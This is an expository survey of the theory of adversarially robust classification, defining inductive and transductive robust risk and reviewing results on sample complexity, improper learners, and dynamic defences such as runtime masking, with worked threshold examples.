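# Inductive and Transductive Robust Risk: Definitions and the Place of the Adversary's Supremum

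## The two definitions and the order in which learner and adversary move

A classifier assigns a label to each input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions noise added to photographs and small stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars. Robust risk is the probability that a classifier makes an error when an adversary may replace each input with any member of a stated set of alternatives and picks the most damaging one.

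The two versions of robust risk differ in who moves first. In the inductive version, the learner chooses a classifier and the adversary then attacks it. In the transductive version, the adversary first alters a whole batch of test inputs, and the learner sees the altered batch before labelling it. Both definitions come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much can be learned from a finite sample of examples.

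### Learning from a random sample

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label. The label is either positive or negative, which most papers write as +1 and −1. The theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from one distribution D over these pairs. D determines how common each kind of input is and how labels relate to inputs, and the learner does not know it. For example, D could describe the scans a hospital takes, each paired with its correct diagnosis. Training and test examples both come from D, which is why the learner can use training examples to predict the labels of test examples.

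A predictor is a fixed function h from inputs to labels. Its 0-1 loss on an input x with correct label y is 1{h(x) ≠ y}, where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The expectation, written E, is the average over random draws, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Because the loss is 1 when h is wrong and 0 when it is right, its expectation is the probability that h errs on a fresh example, which is called the ordinary risk of h.

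No method can make useful predictions on new inputs from a finite sample without some assumption about the data. The usual approach is to choose a set H of predictors, called a hypothesis class, and require the learner to do about as well as the best member of H. If inputs are single numbers, H might consist of all threshold rules, each of which labels numbers positive from some t upwards and negative below it. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives neural networks with a prescribed architecture as an example closer to practice.

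A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any predictor, though H remains the standard of comparison. Suppose that H consists of intervals, each of which labels the points inside it positive, and that a learner takes a majority vote among three of them: from 0 to 5, from 0 to 1, and from 4 to 5. The vote is positive between 0 and 1 and between 4 and 5, but negative in the gap. No single interval labels points this way, so the learner is improper. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes the improper regime as one in which only predictive power at test time matters, not the predictor's form.

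The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold makes the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals have d = 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative. Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have d = 4. Without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d.

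The dual VC dimension d* is defined like the VC dimension d, but with the roles of points and hypotheses exchanged. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of labels is produced by some point. For two thresholds, a point far to the left gets a negative label from both, a point far to the right gets a positive label from both, and a point in between gets a positive label from the lower threshold only. No point gets a positive label from the higher threshold only, so thresholds have d* = 1 as well. For some classes d* is exponential in d. For many natural classes, according to Montasser, the two are equal or at least polynomially related.

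### Robust risk of a fixed predictor

The definition represents the adversary's options as a perturbation set U(x), the set of points with which the adversary may replace an input x. For images, U(x) is often the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small radius γ. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) is never empty, so it need not be a ball or even contain x. A clean point is an input drawn from D, before the adversary changes it, and z denotes a perturbed point.

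The robust risk of a predictor h is

R_U(h; D) = E_{(x, y) ∼ D} [ sup_{z ∈ U(x)} 1{h(z) ≠ y} ].

The robust risk of h is the average, over random examples (x, y) from D, of the supremum of the loss over all points z in U(x). The supremum, sup, of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. For 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, it is 1, although 1 is not in the set. Here the loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so the supremum is the maximum, which is 1 if h mislabels at least one z in U(x) and 0 otherwise. Hanneke and Shaeiri accordingly write the same loss without a supremum, as the indicator that some z in U(x) has a label f(z) different from y.

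The formula uses y, the label of the clean point, which does not change when the adversary moves x. This is sensible for images, since a tumour scan with a few altered pixels is still a tumour scan, but it has consequences near the border between two classes.

For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let the label be positive from 0.5 upwards and negative below, and let U(x) consist of all numbers within 0.1 of x. The threshold at 0.5 labels every clean point correctly, so its ordinary risk is 0. But the adversary can move the clean point 0.45 to 0.52, where the threshold predicts positive, which is an error because the label stays negative. The adversary can cause an error in this way for every clean point from 0.4 up to 0.6 and for no point outside that range, so the robust risk is 0.2.

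Moving the threshold cannot bring the robust risk below 0.2. With the threshold at any t between 0.4 and 0.6, the adversary succeeds on the clean points within 0.1 of t, which again form an interval of length 0.2. All these thresholds therefore have the same robust risk, although their ordinary risk can be as high as 0.1. Outside this range the robust risk is higher. A threshold at 0.7 fails on all clean points from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives a robust risk of 0.3, and by symmetry a threshold at 0.3 has the same robust risk.

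A more complex predictor would not do better either. For each clean point x between 0.3 and 0.5, which has a negative label, the adversary can move both x and the positively labeled point x + 0.2 to x + 0.1. Whatever label a predictor gives x + 0.1, it errs on one of the two original points. Across all such pairs, the errors have a total probability of at least 0.2. In this example the lower bound comes from the overlap of the perturbation sets, so neither more data nor a richer hypothesis class can reduce it.

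OPT_U is the smallest robust risk against U that any hypothesis in the class attains (strictly, it is an infimum, since a class may approach its best value without reaching it). For thresholds in the example, OPT_U is 0.2. A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk against the stated perturbation set. The agnostic setting does not assume realizability and judges a learner by how far its robust risk exceeds OPT_U. The threshold problem is realizable in the ordinary sense, since one threshold labels all clean points correctly, but it is not realizable against perturbations of radius 0.1. It would be if D had no clean points between 0.4 and 0.6.

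If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input, so the robust risk equals the ordinary risk. If U(x) contains x and other points, the robust risk is at least the ordinary risk, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

A learner cannot compute R_U(h; D) because it does not know D, but it can count robust errors on its training data. A robust error is a training example for which some point of the perturbation set gets the wrong label. Robust empirical risk minimization, or RERM, chooses a predictor from the hypothesis class with the fewest robust errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat it as the formal counterpart of adversarial training, in which a neural network is fitted to attacked versions of its training examples. On a small sample, RERM can fail to choose the predictor that generated the labels. Suppose that the training inputs in the threshold example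 are 0.1, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.9. The threshold at 0.5, which generated the labels, makes two robust errors, on 0.45 and 0.52. A threshold at 0.6 makes only one, on 0.52, and every threshold makes at least one.

### Inductive and transductive learning

So far the predictor has been given, but in practice an inductive or transductive learner produces it. An inductive learner uses labelled training data to produce a predictor, a general rule for labelling inputs, before any test input arrives. A transductive learner receives the labelled training data together with the whole unlabelled test set, and outputs labels for that test set only, without having to produce a general rule. If another input arrives later, the inductive learner's predictor can label it immediately, while the transductive learner has to run again.

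Dughmi credits Vladimir Vapnik with the first explicit account of transduction and traces its essential ideas to Vapnik's earlier work with Alexey Chervonenkis. In the afterword to the reissue of *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*, Vapnik (2006) describes the task as using training data and a sequence of test vectors to find the admissible labelling of those vectors with the fewest errors. The motive was that someone who needs only a few answers should not have to find a whole function first.

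Recent theory also uses "transductive" in a narrower sense. In the model that Dughmi describes, an adversary chooses a labelled dataset, the label of a single randomly chosen test point is hidden, and the learner must predict that label. The transductive robust risk defined below instead uses m test points, which are drawn at random from D before the adversary perturbs them.

When an adversary is added to either kind of learning, the order of the symbols in the formula shows when the adversary moves. Suppose an adversary wins 1 if it names the face on which a fair coin lands. If the adversary sees the toss first, it always wins. The value of this game is "E sup", the average over tosses of the best reply to each, which equals 1. If the adversary has to name a face before the toss, the value is "sup E", the best average that any single choice achieves, which equals 1/2. In such expressions,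 whatever is further left happens earlier, and the player on the right can react to it.

The order of moves matters in this field. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gives two expressions that differ only in whether the supremum over z is outside or inside the average over training samples. When it is outside, the adversary must choose z before the training sample is known, and for RERM in the realizable setting the expression goes to zero as the sample grows. When it is inside, the adversary chooses z after the sample is known, and the expression for RERM can stay bounded away from zero.

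### The inductive risk

The definitions of both risks, in the form that later work compares, come from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*. Bold letters stand for lists: **x** and **y** are the n training inputs and their labels, and a tilde marks test data. Write A for the learning rule. In the inductive case A(**x**, **y**) is a predictor, and A(**x**, **y**)(z) is the label that this predictor gives to the point z. The inductive robust risk is

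IR_n(A; D) = E_{(**x**, **y**) ∼ Dⁿ} R_U(A(**x**, **y**); D)

= E_{(**x**, **y**) ∼ Dⁿ} E_{(x, y) ∼ D} sup_{z ∈ U(x)} 1{A(**x**, **y**)(z) ≠ y}.

The notation Dⁿ means n independent draws from D. The first expectation averages over possible training samples, the second over a fresh test example (x, y), which has nothing to do with the training sample. The supremum comes last, immediately before the loss. In the order of play:

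1. Random draws from D supply n labelled training examples. The adversary does not touch them.
2. The learner turns them into a predictor h and cannot revise it afterwards.
3. A further random draw supplies a test example (x, y), of which the learner knew nothing when it chose h.
4. The adversary, who knows h, x and y, picks a point z from U(x).
5. The predictor labels z. The loss is 1 if h(z) differs from y, and 0 otherwise.

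The adversary may also know the training data and the learning rule, but this doesn't help it, because once h is fixed, h alone determines which points of U(x) get the wrong label.

IR is a property of a learning rule at a given sample size n, whereas R_U is a property of one predictor. In the threshold example, suppose the rule puts its threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input, using 0 or 1 if either is missing. The predictor's robust risk is 0.2 whenever the threshold falls between 0.4 and 0.6. The threshold can fall outside that range only if the training sample has no input between 0.3 and 0.5 or none between 0.5 and 0.7, and each of these events has probability 0.8ⁿ. Even then, the threshold stays between 0.25 and 0.75, where the robust risk is at most 0.35. IR therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ, which is less than 0.204 for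 20 training examples.

Much of the literature states its guarantees in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") form. A PAC guarantee requires the robust risk of the learned predictor to be small with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, for a chosen small δ, whereas IR averages the risk over samples. A bound in one form implies a looser bound in the other. If the robust risk is at most ε except with probability δ, then IR is at most ε + δ. Conversely, if IR is at most ε, the robust risk exceeds ε/δ with probability at most δ.

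### The transductive risk

A transductive learner is a different kind of mathematical object. It takes n labelled training examples and m unlabelled inputs, and its output is a list of m labels. Montasser and colleagues measure it by the transductive robust risk,

TR_{n,m}(A; D) = E_{(**x**, **y**) ∼ Dⁿ, (**x̃**, **ỹ**) ∼ Dᵐ} [ sup_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} (1/m) Σᵢ 1{A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**)(z̃_i) ≠ ỹ_i} ].

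The expectation is now over two independent samples, the n training examples and the m test examples. The condition **z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**) means that the adversary chooses the whole list z̃_1, ..., z̃_m, with each z̃_i in U(x̃_i), the perturbation set of the clean test point x̃_i. The expression A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**) is the learner's list of labels for that batch, and A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**)(z̃_i) is the i-th entry. The sum Σᵢ counts the entries that differ from the true labels ỹ_i, and dividing by m gives the average error. This average can take only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, so some batch attains the supremum.

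The order of play is as follows:

1. Random draws from D supply n labelled training examples and, separately, m labelled test examples.
2. The adversary, who knows both sets with all their labels, the distribution D, the perturbation set and the learning rule, replaces each clean test input x̃_i by some z̃_i from U(x̃_i).
3. The learner receives the clean training examples with their labels and the m perturbed test inputs. It sees neither the clean test inputs nor the test labels.
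4. The learner outputs m labels.
5. The score is the share of these labels that differ from the true ones.

An adversary with this much knowledge is a white-box adversary. The learner moves last, but the adversary can predict its labels because the rule A is a fixed function that the adversary knows. The adversary can therefore run A on candidate batches, see which labels would come out, and submit the batch that does the most harm. Moving last still lets the learner's labels depend on the attack, whereas in the inductive game the learner chooses its predictor before the adversary acts.

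**z̃** appears twice inside the loss, which is the main structural feature of the definition. It is the third argument of A, so the learner uses it to produce labels, and it also supplies the points at which the loss evaluates those labels. The adversary therefore cannot show the learner one batch of inputs and score it on another, or perturb the inputs again after seeing the labels. In IR, z appears only once, as the argument of a predictor that the learner chose without seeing z.

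The two definitions also place the supremum differently. IR applies it to one test example at a time, while TR puts it outside the average, so the adversary chooses all m inputs jointly to maximize the total number of errors. The joint choice matters because changing one input in the batch can change the label the learner assigns to another.

A batch of three test points shows how. The distribution and the radius of 0.1 are the same as in the threshold example, and the transductive learner is deliberately crude and ignores its training data. It finds the widest gap between neighbouring test inputs and labels everything below the gap negative and everything above it positive. The clean test inputs are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.75, and their true labels are negative, positive and positive. The gaps are 0.26 and 0.19, so the learner cuts at the first and gets all three labels right.

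Now the adversary moves the third input from 0.75 to 0.85 and leaves the other two where they were. The gaps become 0.26 and 0.29, so the learner cuts at the second gap and gives 0.56 a negative label. The adversary has caused an error on this input by altering only a neighbouring one.

That is also the worst the adversary can do on this draw. The first input can move no higher than 0.40 and the second no lower than 0.46, so the first is always the lowest of the three. The learner always labels the lowest input negative and the highest positive, and both labels are correct here, whether the highest is the second input or the third. Only the middle input can be mislabeled, so the supremum for this draw is 1/3. TR is the average of such values over all random draws of training and test examples. If the threshold had been fixed in advance, moving the third input could have changed only that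 input's label.

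## Robust risk for a predictor fixed in advance, 2014 to 2019

The inductive risk is the older of the two, and it grew out of experiments with image classifiers. Security researchers had already studied how spam and malware get past automatic filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in networks that recognize pictures. They searched for a small change to an image that would maximize a trained network's prediction error. The changes they found were hardly visible to a person but made the network mislabel the image. The same change could also cause an error in a second network trained on different data.

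In these experiments, the network is trained before the attack begins, and the attacker works on one image at a time. Robust risk has the same structure, with h fixed and a separate supremum for each input.

An obvious defence is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that this could help against overfitting but had been impractical, because every training step needed an expensive search for new attacks. They also pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks. With cheaper searches, adversarial training became the standard defence. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write its objective as

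min_θ E [ max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ γ} loss(θ, z) ],

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. To approximate the inner maximum, they start from a random point near x and take 10 or 20 small steps that raise the loss, returning to within γ of x whenever a step leads outside. They then adjust θ to lower the loss at the point they have reached.

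This procedure only approximates RERM. It replaces the count of robust errors with a smooth loss, because gradient steps require a nonzero slope. Its limited search may also miss the most damaging z.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues' network labelled about 90% of attacked test images correctly, not much below its score on the training images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, their network labelled all the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images, though it still got about 87% of unaltered test images right. So a low robust error on the training data did not guarantee a low robust risk, and theorists began to ask how much data would be needed for such a guarantee.

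### Three meanings of an error at a perturbed point

Researchers did not all mean the same thing by a successful attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with h(z), the predicted label of the perturbed point. Let c(x) be the true label of x. An attack can succeed when

- h(z) differs from h(x), the prediction at the original point ("prediction change");
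- h(z) differs from c(x), the true label of the original point ("corrupted instance");
- h(z) differs from c(z), the true label of the perturbed point ("error region").

The U(x) formula uses the corrupted-instance definition, since y is the label of the clean point.

The three agree if h labels every clean point correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. The second condition is plausible for tiny pixel changes to photographs. It fails in the earlier threshold example, where x is uniform between 0 and 1, labels are positive from 0.5 upwards, and perturbations can be as large as 0.1. The table gives the probability of a successful attack on each of three predictors.

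| Predictor | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Always positive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The threshold at 0.5 is the true labelling rule, so it is never wrong. Its error-region risk is 0, but its risk under the other two definitions is 0.2. The threshold at 0.7 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.7, and the adversary can reach that interval from any point between 0.4 and 0.8, so its error-region risk is 0.4. The predictor that always answers "positive" never changes its prediction, so its risk is 0 under the first definition, even though it is wrong on half of all clean points.

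Diochnos and colleagues found that the gap can be large in a basic learning problem. The inputs are random bit strings, and the rules are monotone conjunctions, which are positive when every bit on a given list equals 1. They measured robustness as the average number of bits that an adversary must flip. If the learned rule h has k bits on its list, changing its prediction takes k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ flips on average. Reaching a point where h is wrong takes at most one flip more than the number of bits on the shorter list, whether that is h's or the true rule's. With 100 bits on the learned list and 5 on the true one, h looks very robust by the first measure, which averages about 50 flips, but not by the second, which averages at most 6.

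They recommend the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the perturbed point is misclassified. However, it needs a true label for every point the adversary can reach, while a distribution D over labelled examples supplies labels only for clean points. For theorems about the realizable setting, the choice of definition matters less than it appears from the table. If some hypothesis h* has zero robust risk, it gives all of U(x) the label y for almost every example (x, y). Taking h* as the true labelling then makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions coincide.

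### When the robust risk is well defined

Robust risk is a probability, and probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets. A countable union of measurable sets, meaning a union of sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is also measurable. An uncountable union may not be, and the supremum in robust risk can involve such a union, so the risk may be undefined.

Let A be the region where h predicts negative. A clean point x with a positive label is vulnerable if U(x) contains a point of A. If the adversary can only shift x by one of ten fixed amounts, the vulnerable points form a union of ten shifted copies of A, which is measurable whenever A is. A ball allows uncountably many shifts, so this argument does not apply. If U(x) is an open ball of radius γ, which excludes its boundary, the vulnerable points are those less than γ from A. They form an open set, which is measurable.

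If the perturbation sets are arbitrary, the robust risk may be undefined. Some sets of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be assigned a length. Let N be such a set, and let the adversary replace every x in N with 2 and leave all other inputs unchanged. If every true label is positive and h is negative only at 2, the attack succeeds exactly on N. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of N is undefined, so the robust risk of h is undefined too.

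In their 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues assume in a footnote that all hypotheses and their robust losses are measurable. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead put a condition on U, requiring the set {x : U(x) contains a point of A} to be measurable for every measurable set A. This condition gives every measurable predictor h a well-defined robust risk, because it can be applied to the regions where h predicts negative and positive. The adversary in the last example violates the condition when A is the single point 2.

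A learning rule needs a further measurability assumption, because its predictor varies with the training sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri also assume that the largest and smallest scores their learner gives within U(x) are jointly measurable in the sample and x, which a finite VC dimension does not imply.

### A distribution on which robustness costs more data

Schmidt and colleagues gave the first clear case in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Here p is the number of input coordinates, since d stands for the VC dimension. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is y times a fixed unknown vector θ of length √p, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A typical coordinate of θ has size about 1, while σ may be as large as a small constant times p^{1/4}, so in high dimensions the noise can be much larger than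 the signal in any one coordinate.

One training example is nevertheless enough for ordinary learning. Let w be that example's input multiplied by its label. The predictor labels a new input with the sign of its inner product with w. The signal contributes p to the size of the inner product, and the noise mostly cancels, leaving a small fraction of p. With high probability over the training example, this predictor errs on at most 1% of new inputs.

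An adversary who can shift every coordinate by γ in the harmful direction can change the sum by γ times the total size of the coordinates of w. Those coordinates are mostly noise of size p^{1/4}, so the change is of order γp^{5/4}, which exceeds p once p is large. Averaging w over n examples divides its noise by √n. With n of order √p, the noise per coordinate falls to a constant, and the adversary can change the sum by only a constant times γp, which is less than p if γ is small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that order γ²√p examples are enough for a robust risk of 1%, for γ between p^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4.

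They also prove that no method can do much better. With at most a constant times γ²√p / log p training examples, every learning rule has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/p)/2, however much computing power it uses. A predictor that always gives the same label has a robust risk of 1/2.

The proof draws θ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Let μ be the best estimate of θ from the training sample. A typical coordinate of μ has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the p coordinates is about √(2 log p) times as large. When n is below the stated limit, every coordinate of μ is smaller than γ, so the adversary can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the training sample, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no predictor chosen from that sample can tell them apart. The adversary needs only one shift per class,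 and neither shift depends on the predictor.

The result depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, each coordinate is either +1 or −1, and the adversary can shift it by less than 1. Rounding the coordinates back to ±1 undoes the attack, so a single example is enough for robust learning as well. Linear predictors, which cannot round, still need many more. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice. Adding a rounding-like layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR10.

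In distribution-free learning theory, the number of examples must be enough for every distribution. By that standard, the Gaussian gap does not show that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. The class of linear predictors used here has VC dimension p, so ordinary learning already needs order p examples on the least favourable distribution, more than the √p that robust learning needs on Gaussian data. The distribution-free question is how the number of examples needed for robust learning depends on d.

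### A simple class with a complicated robust loss

Before 2019, theorists justified RERM by uniform convergence. It guarantees that, on a large enough sample, the share of robust errors is close to the robust risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. A hypothesis that makes few robust errors in training therefore also has a low robust risk.

The sample size for uniform convergence depends on the VC dimension of the robust loss class. For each hypothesis h, this class contains the function that maps an example (x, y) to 1 if h errs somewhere in U(x) and to 0 otherwise. Without an adversary, the loss class has the same VC dimension as H, but an adversary can make it arbitrarily larger. Montasser credits Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal with the first example of this, from 2018. Montasser and colleagues independently found a different example and used it to prove their impossibility theorem.

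In the two-point version of the construction, the clean points are 0 and 10, both labeled positive, and the adversary can move each by up to 1. The class has four hypotheses, each positive everywhere except at the points listed.

| Hypothesis | Negative only at | Robust error at 0 | Robust error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | nowhere | no | no |
| h₁₀ | 0.2 | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | 10.2 | no | yes |
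| h₁₁ | 0.4 and 10.4 | yes | yes |

All four combinations of "yes" and "no" occur, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and has VC dimension at least 2.

The hypotheses themselves cannot shatter any two points. To shatter a pair, one hypothesis must label both points negative and another must label only the first negative, but each point is negative under at most one hypothesis. The class therefore has VC dimension 1.

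The same construction works for any number k of clean points, using 2ᵏ hypotheses, no two of which share a negative point. The hypothesis class still has VC dimension 1, but the loss class has VC dimension at least k. Each perturbation set must then contain 2ᵏ⁻¹ different negative points, which is possible in a ball because it has infinitely many points. If perturbation sets have at most s members, a hypothesis class of VC dimension d gives a loss class of VC dimension at most of order d log s, a bound that Montasser attributes to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Uniform convergence then holds, so RERM learns the class robustly.

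### Why every proper learner can fail

A large loss class invalidates one justification for RERM, but it does not prove that RERM fails. Montasser and colleagues later proved that RERM can fail, along with every other proper learner.

For a sample size n, they apply the construction to 3n clean points and keep only the hypotheses that are vulnerable at exactly n of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2n of the 3n points, all labelled positive, and the learner does not know which 2n. For every choice of 2n points, some hypothesis in the class is vulnerable only at the other n, so it has zero robust risk and the problem is realizable.

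When n = 10, there are 30 clean points, of which 20 can occur. Suppose the learner sees 10 different points. It should choose a hypothesis that is robust at all 10, but a proper learner's hypothesis must be vulnerable at 10 points, so these must be among the 20 unseen points. Half of the unseen points can occur, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which half. If the distribution was chosen at random, an average of 5 of the 10 vulnerable points can occur. That is 5 of the 20 possible test points, so the average robust risk is 1/4. Repeated points in the sample only increase this risk.

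Since the learner's expected robust risk, averaged over all such distributions, is at least 1/4, it is at least 1/4 on at least one of them. Let q be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8 on that distribution. The expected risk is then at most q + (1 − q)/8, so q must be at least 1/7. Thus, for every proper learner, there is a realizable distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

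This class depends on the sample size n, and a learner with a larger sample would succeed. To rule out success at any sample size, Montasser and colleagues build one such class for every n, place the classes on separate sets of points, and combine them. Each hypothesis labels the clean points of all the other sets negative, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a hypothesis built for a different set. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, and no proper learner can learn it robustly from any finite number of examples.

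An improper learner can solve the 30-point problem with no data by taking the majority vote of any three hypotheses in the class. At most one of the three labels any given point negative, so the majority is positive everywhere and no attack succeeds. This all-positive predictor is outside the class because every member must be vulnerable at 10 points.

### An improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension

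Voting also works in general. Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for every perturbation set, by an improper learner. In the realizable setting the learner works as follows:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the training data of a certain size, of order d, and collects the resulting hypotheses in a finite pool.
2. It considers all perturbations of all training inputs, with their labels. There may be infinitely many, but the pool can distinguish only finitely many groups of them. The learner keeps one point per group.
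3. It runs a boosting algorithm on these points. In each round it picks a hypothesis from the pool with weighted error below 1/3, then gives more weight to the points which that hypothesis got wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses are right at every point.
4. It keeps a selection of these hypotheses, of order d* in number, whose majority is still right at every point, and outputs their majority vote.

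Step 3 needs a suitable hypothesis in every round, whatever the weights. By ordinary VC theory, there is a set of order d points such that any hypothesis correct on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. These points are perturbations of at most that many training examples. The pool contains the output of RERM on these examples. That output is correct on all their perturbations, including the chosen points, so its weighted error is below 1/3.

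The final vote makes no robust errors on the training data. It also depends on few training examples: order d* hypotheses, each fitted to order d examples. If k of the n examples determine a predictor that makes no robust error on any of the n, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most (k ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k). This compression bound takes the place of uniform convergence. With k of order d·d*, it gives a robust risk of at most ε from a number of examples of order

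(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

In the agnostic setting the bound has the same product d·d*, with 1/ε² in place of 1/ε and further logarithmic factors.

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. For example, if the adversary may replace any input with any other, only predictors that give every point the same label can be robust. In the realizable setting, one training example is then enough to determine the right label, even if H contains every possible predictor.

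The learner is far from practical, since it calls RERM about nᵈ times, but the larger concern was d*, which can be exponential in d, though it is always less than 2^{d+1}. For d = 10 the limit is 2,048, so the product d·d* could reach about 20,000, whereas ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to 10. Nobody had proved that robust learning requires so many. The lower bound in the 2019 paper uses a quantity that never exceeds d, so the number of examples needed might have grown anywhere from linearly to exponentially in d. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a better analysis or a different improper learner could make the dependence linear, and two papers in 2026 showed that it could. Until then, the best general guarantee for inductive robust learning was exponential in d, and it seemed possible that a learner which must fix its predictor before the attack needs that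 many examples.

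## Defenders that see the attacked inputs before they predict, 2019 to mid-2021

The theory up to 2019 concerned predictors that stay fixed while the adversary looks for their errors. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and proposed dynamic models, which keep changing after deployment. He worried less about small perturbations than about an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the classifier mislabels one, and then submits that input repeatedly.

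Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of CIFAR10 images. The attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an error, so with 10,000 submissions it can cause errors on nearly all of the remaining 9,950. To keep the attacker below 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training does not help, because it generally does not lower the error rate on unaltered inputs. Drawing labels at random from a fixed distribution helps only a little, since the attacker can look for an input that the model mislabels more than half the time.

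Robust risk does not cover this attack, because in both IR and TR the clean test points are random draws from D and the adversary chooses only how to perturb them. Goodfellow pointed out that the usual robustness measure is therefore not a true worst case.

The simplest dynamic defence in Goodfellow's paper stores every input it has seen and refuses to label a repeat. This stops the repetition attack, but an attacker with a copy of the model can still find 10,000 different errors in advance and submit each one once. Goodfellow offered the defence as a toy example and hoped for models that change so unpredictably that even an attacker who once knew everything about them would soon be unable to predict their behaviour.

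### Retraining a network near each test input

Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, built a dynamic defence for image classifiers. They started from Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can need much more data, and noted that a deployed network keeps receiving data in the form of test inputs. These inputs have no labels, so adversarial training cannot use them directly. Runtime masking and cleansing uses them to select labelled examples instead:

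1. Before deployment, the defender attacks the training images and stores the results with their correct labels, alongside the originals. For CIFAR10 the store held four attacked images for every clean one.
2. When a test input arrives, the defender finds its nearest neighbours in the store, 1,024 of them for CIFAR10. The distance compares the outputs of a late layer of the network, not the pixels.
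3. The defender retrains the network on these neighbours for a few steps, holding back the nearest fifth to decide when to stop.
4. The retrained network labels the test input.
5. The defender retrains the network briefly on the original training data, to correct any bias from the neighbours, and keeps the resulting weights for the next input.

The attacked images in the store are essential. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an attack moves a photograph of a car among the trucks in the late layer, so its nearest clean neighbours are mostly trucks, and retraining on them would reinforce the error. The attacked training images in the same region come from many classes and carry their correct labels. The patterns that attacks add therefore no longer predict any one class, and retraining on these images makes the network rely less on those patterns, which is the "cleansing". The "masking"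 is that the attacker does not know the weights of the network that will label its input, and so cannot compute which changes would raise the loss most.

Each prediction took about a second on CIFAR10 and 20 to 40 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

The masking depends on what the attacker can observe. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat their defence if it knew all earlier test inputs and could submit its own immediately after them. They considered this unrealistic for a public system, where other people's inputs, which the attacker cannot see, arrive in between. That may be true of some systems, but a defence that relies on it meets a weaker standard than TR, whose white-box adversary knows the whole test set and the learning rule.

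### Arbitrary test inputs and the option to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee against a white-box adversary that may replace a test input with any other input, so U(x) is the whole input space. One of their motivating examples was spammers who get explicit images past a filter by placing a large coloured rectangle over them, a change anyone can see.

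When the adversary has this much freedom, the clean point's label is no longer a sensible standard. The adversary could replace a positive input with an unaltered negative one, and "positive" would still count as the correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use the error-region definition and assume that the true labelling is an unknown function f in the hypothesis class.

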